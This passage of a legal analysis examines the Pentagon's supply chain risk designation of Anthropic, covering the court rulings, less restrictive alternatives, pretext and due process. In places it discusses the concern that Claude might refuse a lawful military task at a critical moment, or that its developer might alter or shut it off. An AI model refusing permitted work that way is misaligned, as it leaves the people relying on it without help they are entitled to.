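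Hegseth repeated the statutory formula on less intrusive measures in his determination, his letter to Anthropic and six identical notices to congressional committees, but he never named an alternative or explained why it would fail. Under Secretary Michael did not mention such measures in his four-page memorandum. In a later declaration for the lawsuit, he asserted that the Department had considered "less restrictive means than exclusion and removal", again without naming any. Judge Lin called Hegseth's statements boilerplate and inferred that he had announced a conclusion without making the reasoned determination that Congress required. She treated the omission as a breach of the statute's procedure and a sign that the decision was arbitrary, and she refused to excuse it as harmless.

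The Department had also broken its own regulation, which still required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, although Congress had dropped that requirement from the statute. The assessment came instead from Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Michael explained that his office had taken over AI assessments in a reorganization, but he did not claim that the Department had amended the regulation.

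Judge Lin thought milder measures were easy to identify. The Department could have used its ordinary procurement powers to remove Claude from national security systems, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help. The Department objected in its reply brief that those powers would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor to other firms, a concern Michael had not raised in his memorandum. The judge also pointed to an existing regulation that bars contractors from most subcontracts above $45,000 with companies that are suspended or debarred (declared ineligible for government contracts). The Department had not explained why such tools were inadequate.

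#### Pretext

Judge Lin also concluded that the Department's reasons appeared pretextual. Michael wrote his memorandum on the first business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. In *Biden v. Texas* (2022), the Supreme Court allowed an agency to reach the result its head already preferred, but that agency had spent six weeks reconsidering the question. Every document supporting Anthropic's designation dated from March 2 or 3 or from the lawsuit, except for an outside vendor's report of February 26, which contained no evidence of the alleged risks.

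The Department's account of the danger also changed. On March 17, Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. Meanwhile, other parts of the government were working with the company the Department treated as hostile. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, senior White House officials discussed collaboration with Amodei, and the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying the model, according to news reports.

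This is good evidence that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic, but weaker evidence that Claude posed no risk, because an official can resent a company that is also an unreliable supplier. A US court can rule against an agency without settling whether Claude posed a risk. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a case about a citizenship question on the census, the Supreme Court required agencies to give their genuine reasons, even if a different and lawful reason might have supported the same decision.

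### The ban on contractors' private dealings

Hegseth's public order that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic had no basis in either statute, as the government conceded in court. Judge Lin declined the government's request to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote because he so clearly lacked the power. The order came from the Secretary, took effect immediately and implied that violators would lose military work. The Department could also have enforced it quietly by giving future contracts to other firms. Several law firms had already told clients that the order could have far-reaching effects and suggested that they reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. At an earlier hearing, the government's lawyer had refused to agree to an injunction against the order.

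In court, the Department of Justice described a much narrower exclusion, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The § 3252 designation would apply only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a military project. Contractors could keep using Claude for commercial work and for other agencies, and could even use it under a general license to write software for a national security system.

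A designation's practical effect may be wider than its legal effect. After the D.C. Circuit's decision, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to the summary of Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that uses Claude in its civilian offices has to keep it separate from its military work and prove it has done so. Some firms will find it cheaper to choose another model. So even if a court strikes down a ban on private dealings, the developer can still lose some of the same customers because of the designation. Any comparison between a designation and a milder measure should include this loss.

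### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit majority applied the broader definition in § 4713. It took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case. Neither word, on this reading, requires a bad motive or secrecy. Anthropic therefore manipulates Claude's design and denies users some of its functions, under these definitions, when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks.

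The majority accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in § 3252.

On milder measures, the majority reasoned that once Hegseth had identified the risk, he could make "a clean break". He did not have to accept the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every possible use of Claude by each of the Department's prime contractors, the firms that contract with it directly. According to a summary of the D.C. Circuit case, the majority concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job.

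Much of the pretext argument also fails under the majority's reading of the definition. If a supplier becomes a risk by insisting on restrictions, evidence that the Department acted because Anthropic did so supports the designation. Judge Lin took the same evidence to show that officials had used a sabotage law to win a contract dispute. The disagreement about pretext was therefore largely about what the two statutes cover.

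#### Judge Henderson's dissent and the rehearing petition

Judge Henderson thought the majority had misread "manipulate". The word comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and courts often interpret a general word in light of the words around it. She concluded that it covers only "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", and cited the legislative history's reference to "nefarious actors" as support. In her view, the statute did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government disliked.

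She also warned that the broader definition would affect other companies. Under it, a contractor that is willing and able to enforce a restriction the Department finds unreasonable counts as a definite manipulator, not just a possible one. Any company that replaces Anthropic will therefore have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated too.

The wording partly supports both sides. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one verb, which it would hardly have needed to do if every verb already implied malice, and "extract data" does not require malice on its face. But under the majority's dictionary definition, every software company manipulates its product by designing it, and almost any license term denies the customer some use, so the definition covers every vendor and does not help an official decide which ones are dangerous.

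If nearly every supplier meets the definition, the written findings must distinguish an ordinary commercial restriction from a threat to national security. The majority broadened the definition and also accepted a fairly minimal answer on less intrusive alternatives, so little in the statute now protects a company that openly limits how customers use its product. According to CCIA, Judge Henderson's dissent dealt only with the definition. No judge on the panel wrote against the clean-break reasoning.

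Anthropic has petitioned the full court to reconsider the panel's ruling. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of that ruling when Congress's own words suggest a narrower set of threats. Frazier concedes that hearings, reports and floor statements cannot decide a case alone, but notes that Supreme Court justices of differing outlooks have recently been willing to consult them.

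### The risk from future versions of Claude

The government's best argument is that each new version of Claude may contain new restrictions. Anthropic cannot update Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. The military also cannot keep an old version forever while its adversaries improve theirs. As the D.C. Circuit majority put it, the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This argument does not depend on Anthropic secretly sabotaging a model that the military is already using. Anthropic had no access to deployed models, and the government eventually told Judge Lin that real-time access was not its true concern.

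Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of written principles that it calls a constitution, which includes respect for privacy and political freedom. Anthropic can revise those principles, and no one can fully predict how a model will apply them in an unfamiliar situation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing Judge Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Judge Katsas said it "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quoted the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, as describing a "very real prospect of new red lines". A commander who finds a new restriction during an operation has a problem whether or not anyone at Anthropic meant harm. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First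 Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in the D.C. Circuit, likewise argued that a vendor's power to withhold, alter or condition access creates an operational risk even without intent to sabotage.

The Department also had some evidence specific to Anthropic. Michael declared that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. An unnamed Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record linked this to the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to the defense software company Palantir. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei told the Department that the company did not object to that use.

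Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. One refusal the government cited in California occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked promptly with its partners to fix the problem. The military uses Claude Gov, a separate family of models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing in military systems. Training can still make a model reluctant to do things that the contract allows, so the D.C. Circuit majority's concern remains. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left trust as the only difference between Anthropic and its competitors.

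Trust is a legitimate reason to choose one supplier over another. A company that has publicly ruled out two lawful uses is more likely to rule out a third than one that has accepted every lawful use. That is a good reason not to build critical systems around Claude, but it does not show that the Department needed a supply chain designation to avoid doing so.

### What the finding must contain

Section 3252 firmly supports Judge Lin's demand for reasoning, because an official cannot give Congress a discussion of the measures considered without having considered any. A government lawyer could reply that the statute requires a "determination in writing" about alternatives but requires a discussion only in the notice to Congress. On this view, Hegseth owed an explanation to legislators and not to Anthropic.

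A bare statement should not be enough. If it were, an official could copy the same sentence into every designation, and the required finding would not limit what officials could do. Neither Congress nor a judge could tell whether anyone had considered less intrusive measures. The same reasoning applies to § 4713, which requires the official to consider whatever the supplier has submitted before making the determination. An official who has read a supplier's proposals for milder measures should be able to say why they would not work.

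The D.C. Circuit's clean-break reasoning raises a further difficulty because, since *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), US courts have upheld an agency's discretionary decision only on grounds the agency itself relied on. If Hegseth rejected a use-by-use inquiry because it would take too long, a court can defer to that judgment, but a judge or government lawyer cannot supply the reason for him afterwards. In the California case, nothing in the file showed that he had considered such an inquiry in March. The D.C. Circuit was also reviewing the Department's refusal in June to reconsider, and any reasons given in that decision would count in the government's favor.

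A one-page explanation that named the obvious alternatives and gave a reason for rejecting each would probably have satisfied Judge Lin on this point, although Anthropic would still have won on the definition.

### When a milder measure is reasonably available

The statutes do not define "reasonably available", but they require only that an alternative be available "to reduce" the risk, not to eliminate it. A literal reading would defeat almost every exclusion, because nearly any precaution reduces a risk slightly. A more sensible reading ties this wording to the necessity finding, so that an alternative must reduce the risk enough that national security no longer requires the exclusion. This reading still favors the supplier more than a rule that let the government reject any alternative that leaves some risk.

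It is also unclear how much trouble an agency must take to rule out alternatives. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that delay, expense and uncertainty can make an alternative unavailable. That is reasonable for a review of every use of Claude by every prime contractor, particularly during a war. But the Department allowed months for the removal, and Hegseth expected Anthropic to keep serving the military during that time. Anthropic pointed out in its stay motion that this contradicted the ban on other contractors' using Claude. The government can answer that tolerating a risk while replacing a system is different from accepting it indefinitely. Even so, the Department had to learn where its contractors used Claude in order to remove it, so it could not have avoided a large part of the inquiry that the majority thought too burdensome.

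A use-by-use inquiry was also the most laborious alternative. Congress had already listed many of the others in another provision of the U.S. Code. That provision sets out the Department's ordinary tools, including contract requirements, technical evaluation of bids, checks on whether a contractor is responsible, and suspension and debarment. Section 3252 procedures are one item on that list.

| Milder measure | What it would have achieved | What it would have left unsolved |
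|---|---|---|
| Not renewing Anthropic's contracts, or ending them early | No more direct reliance on Claude | Claude inside products bought from other contractors |
| A clause in other contractors' agreements | No Claude in the military work that the clause covers | Existing contracts, until the Department changes them |
| Excluding Claude from selected uses | Another supplier for autonomous weapons and surveillance | Possible new restrictions on other uses |
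| Testing each version before deployment | Early discovery of refusals and some hidden faults | Faults that tests miss, and the need for a replacement |
| Suspension or debarment, with notice | No new subcontracts above $45,000 in most cases | Off-the-shelf products, which the rule exempts |

The Department and its cloud providers already evaluated each new Claude model before approving it for operations, and the Department decided when to deploy it. Testers compared the model's answers with those of earlier models and of people, using prompts that imitated real tasks. They could have found a new restriction before it affected an operation, and the Department could have kept the old version in service while looking for another supplier. But tests cover only a sample of situations, and a failed test does not provide a working replacement. Testing would therefore have reduced the risk of an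 unexpected restriction more than the risk of depending on Anthropic. The government offered no evidence that the existing tests were inadequate, and it did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's technology had found any tampering.

Debarment is a doubtful example of a milder measure. It offers better procedural protection, but it normally applies across the whole executive branch, so it would have excluded Anthropic from far more business than a § 3252 designation. It also requires a cause such as fraud or serious failure to perform, and refusing a new contract term is neither. Judge Lin was right that the Department should have explained why it did not use such tools, but it could probably have justified not using debarment.

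Ending Anthropic's contracts and adding a clause to other contractors' agreements would have come closest to the same protection. Ending the contracts would have removed Claude from the Department's direct purchases, and the clause would have kept it out of systems built by others. The Department was already changing its AI contracts to add the "any lawful use" clause. Amending existing contracts would have taken months, but so did the removal the Department ordered. These measures would also have spared the developer a formal finding that it threatens national security, which can deter customers with no connection to the military.

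### Choosing a vendor and excluding a subcontractor

No one disputes that the Department may refuse to buy Claude from Anthropic. The government argues that the Department should therefore also be able to refuse Claude when Palantir or another contractor includes it in a larger product.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, and § 4713 expressly allows an agency to bar subcontracts. But a customer normally specifies what it wants in the contract. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the Department of Justice acknowledged this in the California case, telling the court that the Department of War could decide to stop contractors from using Claude even as a programming tool, but that such a direction would not come from the § 3252 designation. So by the government's own account, an ordinary instruction to contractors could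 go further than the designation did. That makes it hard to argue that no milder measure was reasonably available, at least without explaining why such instructions would be too slow or too easy to evade.

The Department's freedom to choose a vendor also covers only its own work, not what a contractor buys for its commercial business or for another agency. Judge Lin accepted that freedom but still struck down the designation, because the Department could choose its vendors without declaring Anthropic a potential saboteur.

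### Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security

The D.C. Circuit had already considered a software ban in a case brought by Kaspersky Lab, a Russian cybersecurity company. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's products, and Congress then banned them from federal systems by statute. The government feared that Russia could exploit antivirus software's deep access to computers. Kaspersky argued that the statute was an unconstitutional bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or company without trial.

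In *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the court upheld the ban. It asked whether the burden was so disproportionate that the protective purpose was no longer believable. Removing a product from government networks easily met that test, given how much damage an intrusion could do. The court did not require Congress to choose the least burdensome option or to match the burden precisely to the threat.

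The Kaspersky ruling helps the government show that excluding a supplier can be a precaution instead of a punishment. It does not settle Anthropic's case, because the Kaspersky court applied a constitutional limit on Congress, while Anthropic relied on conditions that Congress had placed on officials. Congress can ban a product without ruling out milder measures and still require a Secretary to rule them out before acting alone.

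The Kaspersky facts also fit the narrower definition of supply chain risk better than Anthropic's do. The danger came from a foreign government that might misuse Kaspersky's software with or without the company's help. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" will subvert a system, so an official could use it against an innocent supplier whose product a hostile state could exploit. Judge Lin's reading preserves that power but requires the official to identify the adversary and the possible sabotage, which the Department could have done for Kaspersky but did not do for Anthropic.

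## Notice and a hearing before the government acts

An official who decides that a company is a security threat may have the facts wrong, and often only the company can point out the mistake. Section 4713 gives the company a right to respond, but § 3252 does not. The Fifth Amendment's due process clause provides a separate right that applies whichever statute the government uses.

A prior hearing means notice of the government's grounds and a chance to answer them before the action takes effect. It need not resemble a trial. In national security cases, US courts have usually found it sufficient for the government to send a letter stating its unclassified grounds and allow enough time for a written reply.

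Judges analyze a due process claim in two steps. The company must first show that the government took away its liberty or property, and "liberty" includes some harm to reputation. A company that can't show this is owed no process, however careless the official was. Otherwise, the judge decides what process the government owed and when.

### The "stigma-plus" rule

A damaging label counts as a loss of liberty only if the government also changes the company's legal status. This "stigma-plus" rule comes from two Supreme Court cases. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), a police chief posted notices in liquor stores forbidding the sale of alcohol to a named woman. The Court held that she should have had notice and a hearing first. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police gave merchants a flyer listing a man among "active shoplifters", although no court had convicted him. He lost because the flyer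 hurt his reputation without taking away any legal right, whereas the notices took away Constantineau's right to buy alcohol.

For companies, the "plus" is often the loss of government business. Judge Garcia (2026) explained for the D.C. Circuit in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* that a company's legal status changes when the government automatically excludes it from some category of future contracts. The company does not have to name a particular contract it wanted. A company can also succeed by showing stigma so severe that it "broadly precludes" the company from its chosen trade.

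Harm from customers' reactions does not, on its own, entitle a company to a hearing before the government acts. In *General Electric v. Jackson* (2010), General Electric complained that federal clean-up orders lowered its share price and damaged its brand. The D.C. Circuit said those losses came from the market's response, not from the orders themselves.

The Department of War could therefore have let Anthropic's contracts expire without a hearing, because doing so would not have attached a damaging label to the company. Anthropic would also have had no due process claim if the Department had called Claude unreliable at a press conference, even if private customers had left as a result. This leaves a gap in protection for AI developers, whose customers follow security warnings closely. But a broader rule would require officials to hold a hearing before they warned the public about anything,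 including a model that was actually dangerous.

The Northern District of California readily found both elements in Anthropic's case. The designation labeled Anthropic an "adversary", and the government's measures barred it from federal work and from business with defense contractors. The government argued that Anthropic had suffered no stigma, citing reports from April and June that its revenue was growing. Judge Lin gave those reports little weight because her injunction had blocked the measures since March. She did not consider whether Anthropic also had a property interest in its existing contracts.

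### The three Mathews factors

To decide what process the government owes, judges use a balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge was receiving federal disability benefits when officials concluded that he had recovered. They told him in a letter what they proposed to do and why, and invited him to send more information, but he could have an oral hearing only after the payments stopped. The Supreme Court upheld that procedure after weighing three factors:

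- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure will lead to a mistake, and how much further safeguards would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost and delay of those safeguards.

The Court saw no need for an oral hearing before Eldridge's benefits ended because they did not depend on financial need, he could recover missed payments if he won, and the decision to end benefits relied mostly on doctors' reports, which the Court considered generally reliable. Although Eldridge lost, he had received written notice and a chance to reply, both of which Anthropic later said it had been denied.

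**The private interest.** A frontier developer usually has more at stake than Eldridge did in one respect, because it cannot recover its losses. The D.C. Circuit accepted this about Anthropic in April. Customers who have rebuilt their products around another model may not return even if the developer wins in court. The size of the interest also depends on the scope of the action. Losing one agency's business might cost a developer very little, while an order to withdraw its main model could put it out of business.

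**The risk of a mistake.** Officials may misunderstand an AI system more easily than a medical file. A model's behavior depends on its version, its safeguards and who is running it, and the developer may be the only party that knows all of this. The developer can often correct a technical mistake in a few pages. A reply is less useful if officials are really worried that the developer won't cooperate in future, because no document can disprove a prediction. But officials base such predictions on past incidents, and the developer may be able to show that they misunderstood one.

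The importance of national security does not by itself give the government a strong interest in acting without notice. The judge has to ask what harm a hearing would cause. Writing a letter and reading the reply take little effort, and the government can leave out classified information. The main harm is delay, so most disputes over prior hearings in security cases depend on whether the government could wait.

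### The duty to disclose unclassified evidence

The rules for the notice and hearing a company should receive before a security designation began in D.C. Circuit cases about alleged terrorist organizations. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), the Secretary of State had designated two Iranian opposition groups without advance notice. The court held that once she had tentatively decided to designate them, she should have notified them, disclosed the unclassified material she meant to use, and let them respond at least in writing. She could keep classified evidence secret. In 2010, the court again ruled for one of the groups in *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. Department of State*. The group had been able to submit evidence for its removal from the list, but it could not answer the unclassified evidence against it because it had not seen that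 evidence.

The D.C. Circuit has held that a foreign organization with no property or presence in the United States has no due process rights. The National Council had an office in Washington, but a foreign AI developer that operates entirely abroad might have no right to a hearing before a US ban.

*Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014) extended the disclosure duty to an ordinary business dispute. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought four companies that planned to build wind farms in Oregon, near a Navy training area. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the companies after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that examines foreign acquisitions for security risks. Ralls met with officials and answered their questions, but they never showed it their unclassified evidence. The court held that Ralls had lost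 property without due process, because it could not respond to concerns it did not know about. A developer ordered to withdraw a model could make a similar argument about its intellectual property and customer contracts.

#### Hesai v. Department of Defense

On August 18, 2026, the D.C. Circuit applied the same requirements to Hesai, a technology company that makes lidar sensors, which measure distances with laser light and help self-driving cars detect their surroundings. Congress requires the Secretary of Defense to publish an annual list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. The Department of Defense may not buy from listed companies, which also lose access to certain contracts, grants and loans from the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy. The statute does not expressly require the Secretary to notify a company before listing it.

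The Secretary listed Hesai in January 2024, and Hesai sued in May. In October, while the suit was pending, the Secretary withdrew the listing and immediately replaced it with a new one based on additional evidence. Hesai saw that evidence only after the decision was final. The district court held that any violation was harmless because Hesai had not shown that an earlier hearing would have helped.

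The three appeal judges unanimously reversed. They held that the label and the automatic loss of eligibility satisfied the stigma-plus rule, and that the Secretary should first have disclosed the unclassified evidence and considered a reply. The government argued that advance notice could help companies hide their ties to China, for instance by moving assets into new entities. Garcia answered that the Secretary had not explained how Hesai would do this, as a publicly traded company that already knew from its place on the list that the Department was interested in it.

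A company's choice of argument can greatly affect whether its due process claim succeeds. Four days before the Hesai decision, Judge Garcia (2026) wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion in the drone maker DJI's challenge to its place on the same list. For its due process claim, DJI argued only that the designation broadly shut it out of its trade, and the court rejected the claim, as McNabb (2026) reported in *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*. A large AI developer with many private customers would probably also struggle to show that it had been shut out of its trade, so it would do better to rely on lost eligibility for contracts, as Hesai did.

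Although Hesai won, the court left the designation in force while sending the matter back to the Secretary, as it had done with the Iranian groups. The Secretary had already listed Hesai again in June 2026, this time with published reasons. A new hearing may help, but that can take years. The State Department removed the People's Mojahedin from its terrorist list in 2012, two years after the group won in court and after a long lobbying campaign by the group's supporters.

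### When the government may act first

The government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards in cases of exigency, meaning urgency specific enough to justify the delay. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors ordered a warehouse to hand over 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten. The Supreme Court held that the city could seize and destroy such food without a prior hearing, since people might otherwise eat it. The owner could sue for damages if the poultry turned out to be sound. The city probably had time for a hearing, because it could have sealed the warehouse and heard the owner while the poultry stayed frozen. But the danger was immediate if the food reached a shop, and damages could compensate the owner for a mistake.

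In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that requires inspectors to stop surface coal mining immediately, without a prior hearing, if it creates an imminent danger to the public or threatens significant, imminent environmental harm. Inspectors would sometimes be wrong, but a landslide or flood could happen before a hearing took place. Congress had also given inspectors fairly specific criteria for recognizing an emergency. A mine operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days, and a shutdown order expired after 30 days unless the government held a public hearing.

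In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, to suspend a bank president without a prior hearing. A grand jury had indicted him for making false statements to the agency. The agency suspended him to protect depositors and public confidence in the bank, since a bank can collapse quickly once customers become nervous. The Court accepted the suspension largely because the grand jury, which was independent of the agency, had already found probable cause. The president could get a hearing within 30 days of asking for one and a decision within another 60.

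Sometimes advance notice would defeat the government's purpose. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), the Supreme Court let officials seize a yacht without warning because its owner or user could have moved, hidden or destroyed it. The same reasoning applies to bank accounts, which a suspected terrorist group could empty in minutes. The D.C. Circuit has occasionally gone further. In *Palestine Information Office v. Shultz* (1988), it let the government close a foreign mission without a prior hearing because international relations can change quickly. Garcia distinguished both cases in *Hesai* because the Secretary had not shown that notice would frustrate the listing.

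Some AI emergencies would meet this standard. Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, which are the numbers needed to run a copy. Notice could prompt the developer to publish them sooner, and no order could retrieve the copies. An official could reasonably act before giving notice, as with the yacht. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, however, the developer can switch it off at any time, so the harm from waiting is limited to what users can do with it during the notice period. That harm could be catastrophic if they are already using the model to attack a power grid, but it may be small if the official is worried about next year's version.

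The older cases also suggest that an official who acts before holding a hearing should take other precautions. AI regulators have no equivalent of a grand jury, but an agency could ask outside experts to confirm the danger, or promise to decide on the developer's reply within days. These precautions would reduce the harm if the official was wrong, but they would not substitute for an actual emergency.

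### A technical mistake about Claude

Section 4713(c) lets the agency head temporarily delay notice to the supplier if "an urgent national security interest requires the immediate exercise of the authority". The agency must then give the supplier notice and a chance to answer as soon as practicable after dealing with the urgent matter. Hegseth relied on this exception. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic complains that he invoked urgency in "a single conclusory sentence".

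Anthropic knew in February that the Department objected to its contract terms. But it learned the factual case for calling it a supply chain risk only after it sued, when the Department disclosed Michael's memorandum. The main danger Michael described was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if it thought the Department had crossed one of its red lines. He also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

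Anthropic could have corrected both points immediately. Once the Department is running a Claude model, the model does not learn from new data or change on its own, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. Anthropic also cannot see the military's prompts. The government version records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitoring system cannot intervene. Anthropic gave this account in sworn declarations, and the government offered no evidence against it.

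The Northern District of California treated the mistake as strong evidence under the second *Mathews* factor, because notice and a reply would have exposed it. By then the government was relying instead on the risk that a future model might contain hidden vulnerabilities. Judge Lin replied that this risk was not urgent, since the Department controlled when any new model went into service. The government therefore would have had time to send a letter about that risk, and the danger that might have justified acting within days did not exist.

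The government also argued that § 3252 lets the Secretary limit disclosure and that Anthropic could seek reconsideration or sue afterwards. Judge Lin answered that following a statute does not excuse a constitutional violation. She saw no sign that secrecy had prevented notice, because the government had filed the whole administrative record on the public docket. She accepted that many § 3252 designations could lawfully take effect without a prior hearing, such as those made in a real emergency or against a foreign adversary with no due process rights. But Anthropic was a domestic company with substantial government business, so she followed *Hesai*, decided nine days earlier, and ruled for Anthropic.

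### The D.C. Circuit's answer

The D.C. Circuit majority, by contrast, found that the Department had "promptly notified the company of the exclusion and its supporting rationale" and then let it respond. Bot Mutiny reported that the majority considered a hearing after the exclusion constitutionally sufficient because the Department needed to move quickly.

In September, the majority rejected the § 4713 claim on a different ground, holding that any error was harmless. The Department had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to change his decision. The majority wrote that Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge" and so could not show that the lack of an earlier one had harmed it. This meant the majority did not need to decide, for the statutory claim, "what qualifies as an urgent national-security interest", which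 the same three judges had listed in April among the case's difficult questions, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

The government's claim of urgency had some basis. The United States was in an active military conflict, and the Department was unsure that Claude would perform as needed. If the model refused a task at a critical moment, soldiers might die before anyone could arrange a replacement. This risk existed whether or not Anthropic could access a deployed system, because the restrictions were already trained into the model.

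But the Department's own timetable makes it hard to see why it could not wait for a reply. Thirty days' notice given on February 27 would have ended on March 29, with most of the planned six-month transition still ahead. Michael was still negotiating with Anthropic when the designation arrived. A commander worried about a refusal could also have stopped using Claude for critical tasks immediately, without designating Anthropic.

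Advance notice would not have helped Anthropic undermine the exclusion either, because it could not hide or damage models already on military systems. The UK Supreme Court majority reasoned similarly about notice in *Bank Mellat*.

### Whether the ruling fits with Hesai

The two D.C. Circuit decisions, issued five weeks apart, seem inconsistent on harmless error. In *Hesai*, the government argued that the company had identified no evidence that might have changed the Secretary's mind. The court replied that an agency's complete failure to follow required procedures is not harmless "if there is any uncertainty at all as to the effect". In the Anthropic case, however, the majority expected the company to show that earlier notice would have helped it.

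The cases can reasonably be distinguished. Hesai could not answer the evidence before the Secretary made a final decision, so the judges could only guess how the Secretary would have responded. Anthropic had seen the evidence and replied, and the Department rejected its reply, so another exchange of letters might have achieved nothing. The Department also took 91 days from its first notice to its final refusal, close to the 90 days the Supreme Court accepted in *Mallen*, although Mallen also had the protection of a grand jury.

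A late reply is still less useful than an early one, because an official who has announced a decision and is defending it has much more reason to reject a correction than one who is still deciding. Hegseth had told the public on February 27 that "This decision is final", and by June his Department was defending the designation in two courts. Anthropic's evidence led the government to change its account of the danger, but not the result. Nobody can be sure that Hegseth would have chosen a designation in March if he had known that its main factual basis was wrong. Under the standard in *Hesai*, that uncertainty should have been enough.

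The constitutional ruling is harder to reconcile with *Hesai*, which required a "particularized" explanation of why notice would harm national security. The majority held that a later hearing satisfied the Constitution because the matter was urgent. A military conflict makes the explanation *Hesai* required easier to give, and courts defer more to the government in wartime, but the conflict alone does not explain why the Department could use Claude for months when it could not wait for a reply. Section 4713(c) does not settle the matter, because Congress cannot authorize an agency to provide less process than the Constitution requires.

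One D.C. Circuit panel cannot overrule another, so *Hesai* bound the Anthropic panel, and only the full court or the Supreme Court can change the rule. Anthropic relies on this in its petition for rehearing, where it argues that an American company with a long record of government work has received "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations", as Bot Mutiny reported. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the Department did eventually consider Anthropic's reply, and the Iranian groups stayed on the list after winning. But the court did hold that the State Department acted unconstitutionally by not hearing those groups first, and it accepted the same omission in Anthropic's case.

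If the panel's reasoning on harmless error stands, agencies will have little reason to give notice early. An official could exclude a developer first, send the evidence once it sues, reject its reply, and then argue that the missing hearing made no difference. The developer would lose customers during this process. But Anthropic might gain little from winning on this point alone. If the full court followed the remedy in *Hesai*, it would leave the exclusion in force and send the matter back to Hegseth.

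## When restricting an AI model restricts speech

A developer can propose a milder measure at a hearing, but the hearing does not oblige the government to choose one. Outside the procurement statutes, US law usually requires this only when the government burdens a protected right. For an AI developer, the most promising right is freedom of speech. If withdrawing a model restricts speech, a court will normally apply intermediate or strict scrutiny, and only strict scrutiny requires the least restrictive means.

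Four things connected with an AI model might count as speech, and a court could protect some but not others:

- **Source code:** the human-readable programs that engineers write to train and run the model.
- **Weights:** the model's numbers, often many billions of them, which training sets and no programmer writes.
- **Outputs:** the text and images the model produces, and the actions it takes through other software.
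- **The developer's statements and safety choices:** what the company says in public, and what it decides the model should refuse to do.

A company's public statements about AI policy are plainly speech, but the Supreme Court has not decided how the First Amendment applies to a model's weights or outputs.

### The argument for protecting models

The case for treating an order against a model as a restriction on speech goes roughly as follows:

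1. Writing that conveys ideas to people is speech, even if a machine can also execute it.
2. A company that selects and arranges material by its own standards is expressing itself, even if software does the selecting.
3. An AI developer does something similar when it trains a model to favor some answers and refuse others.
4. Users have a right to receive the resulting text, whether or not the model has rights of its own.
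5. An order to withdraw or change the model therefore restricts speech, and the government must justify it under heightened scrutiny.

#### Code and weights

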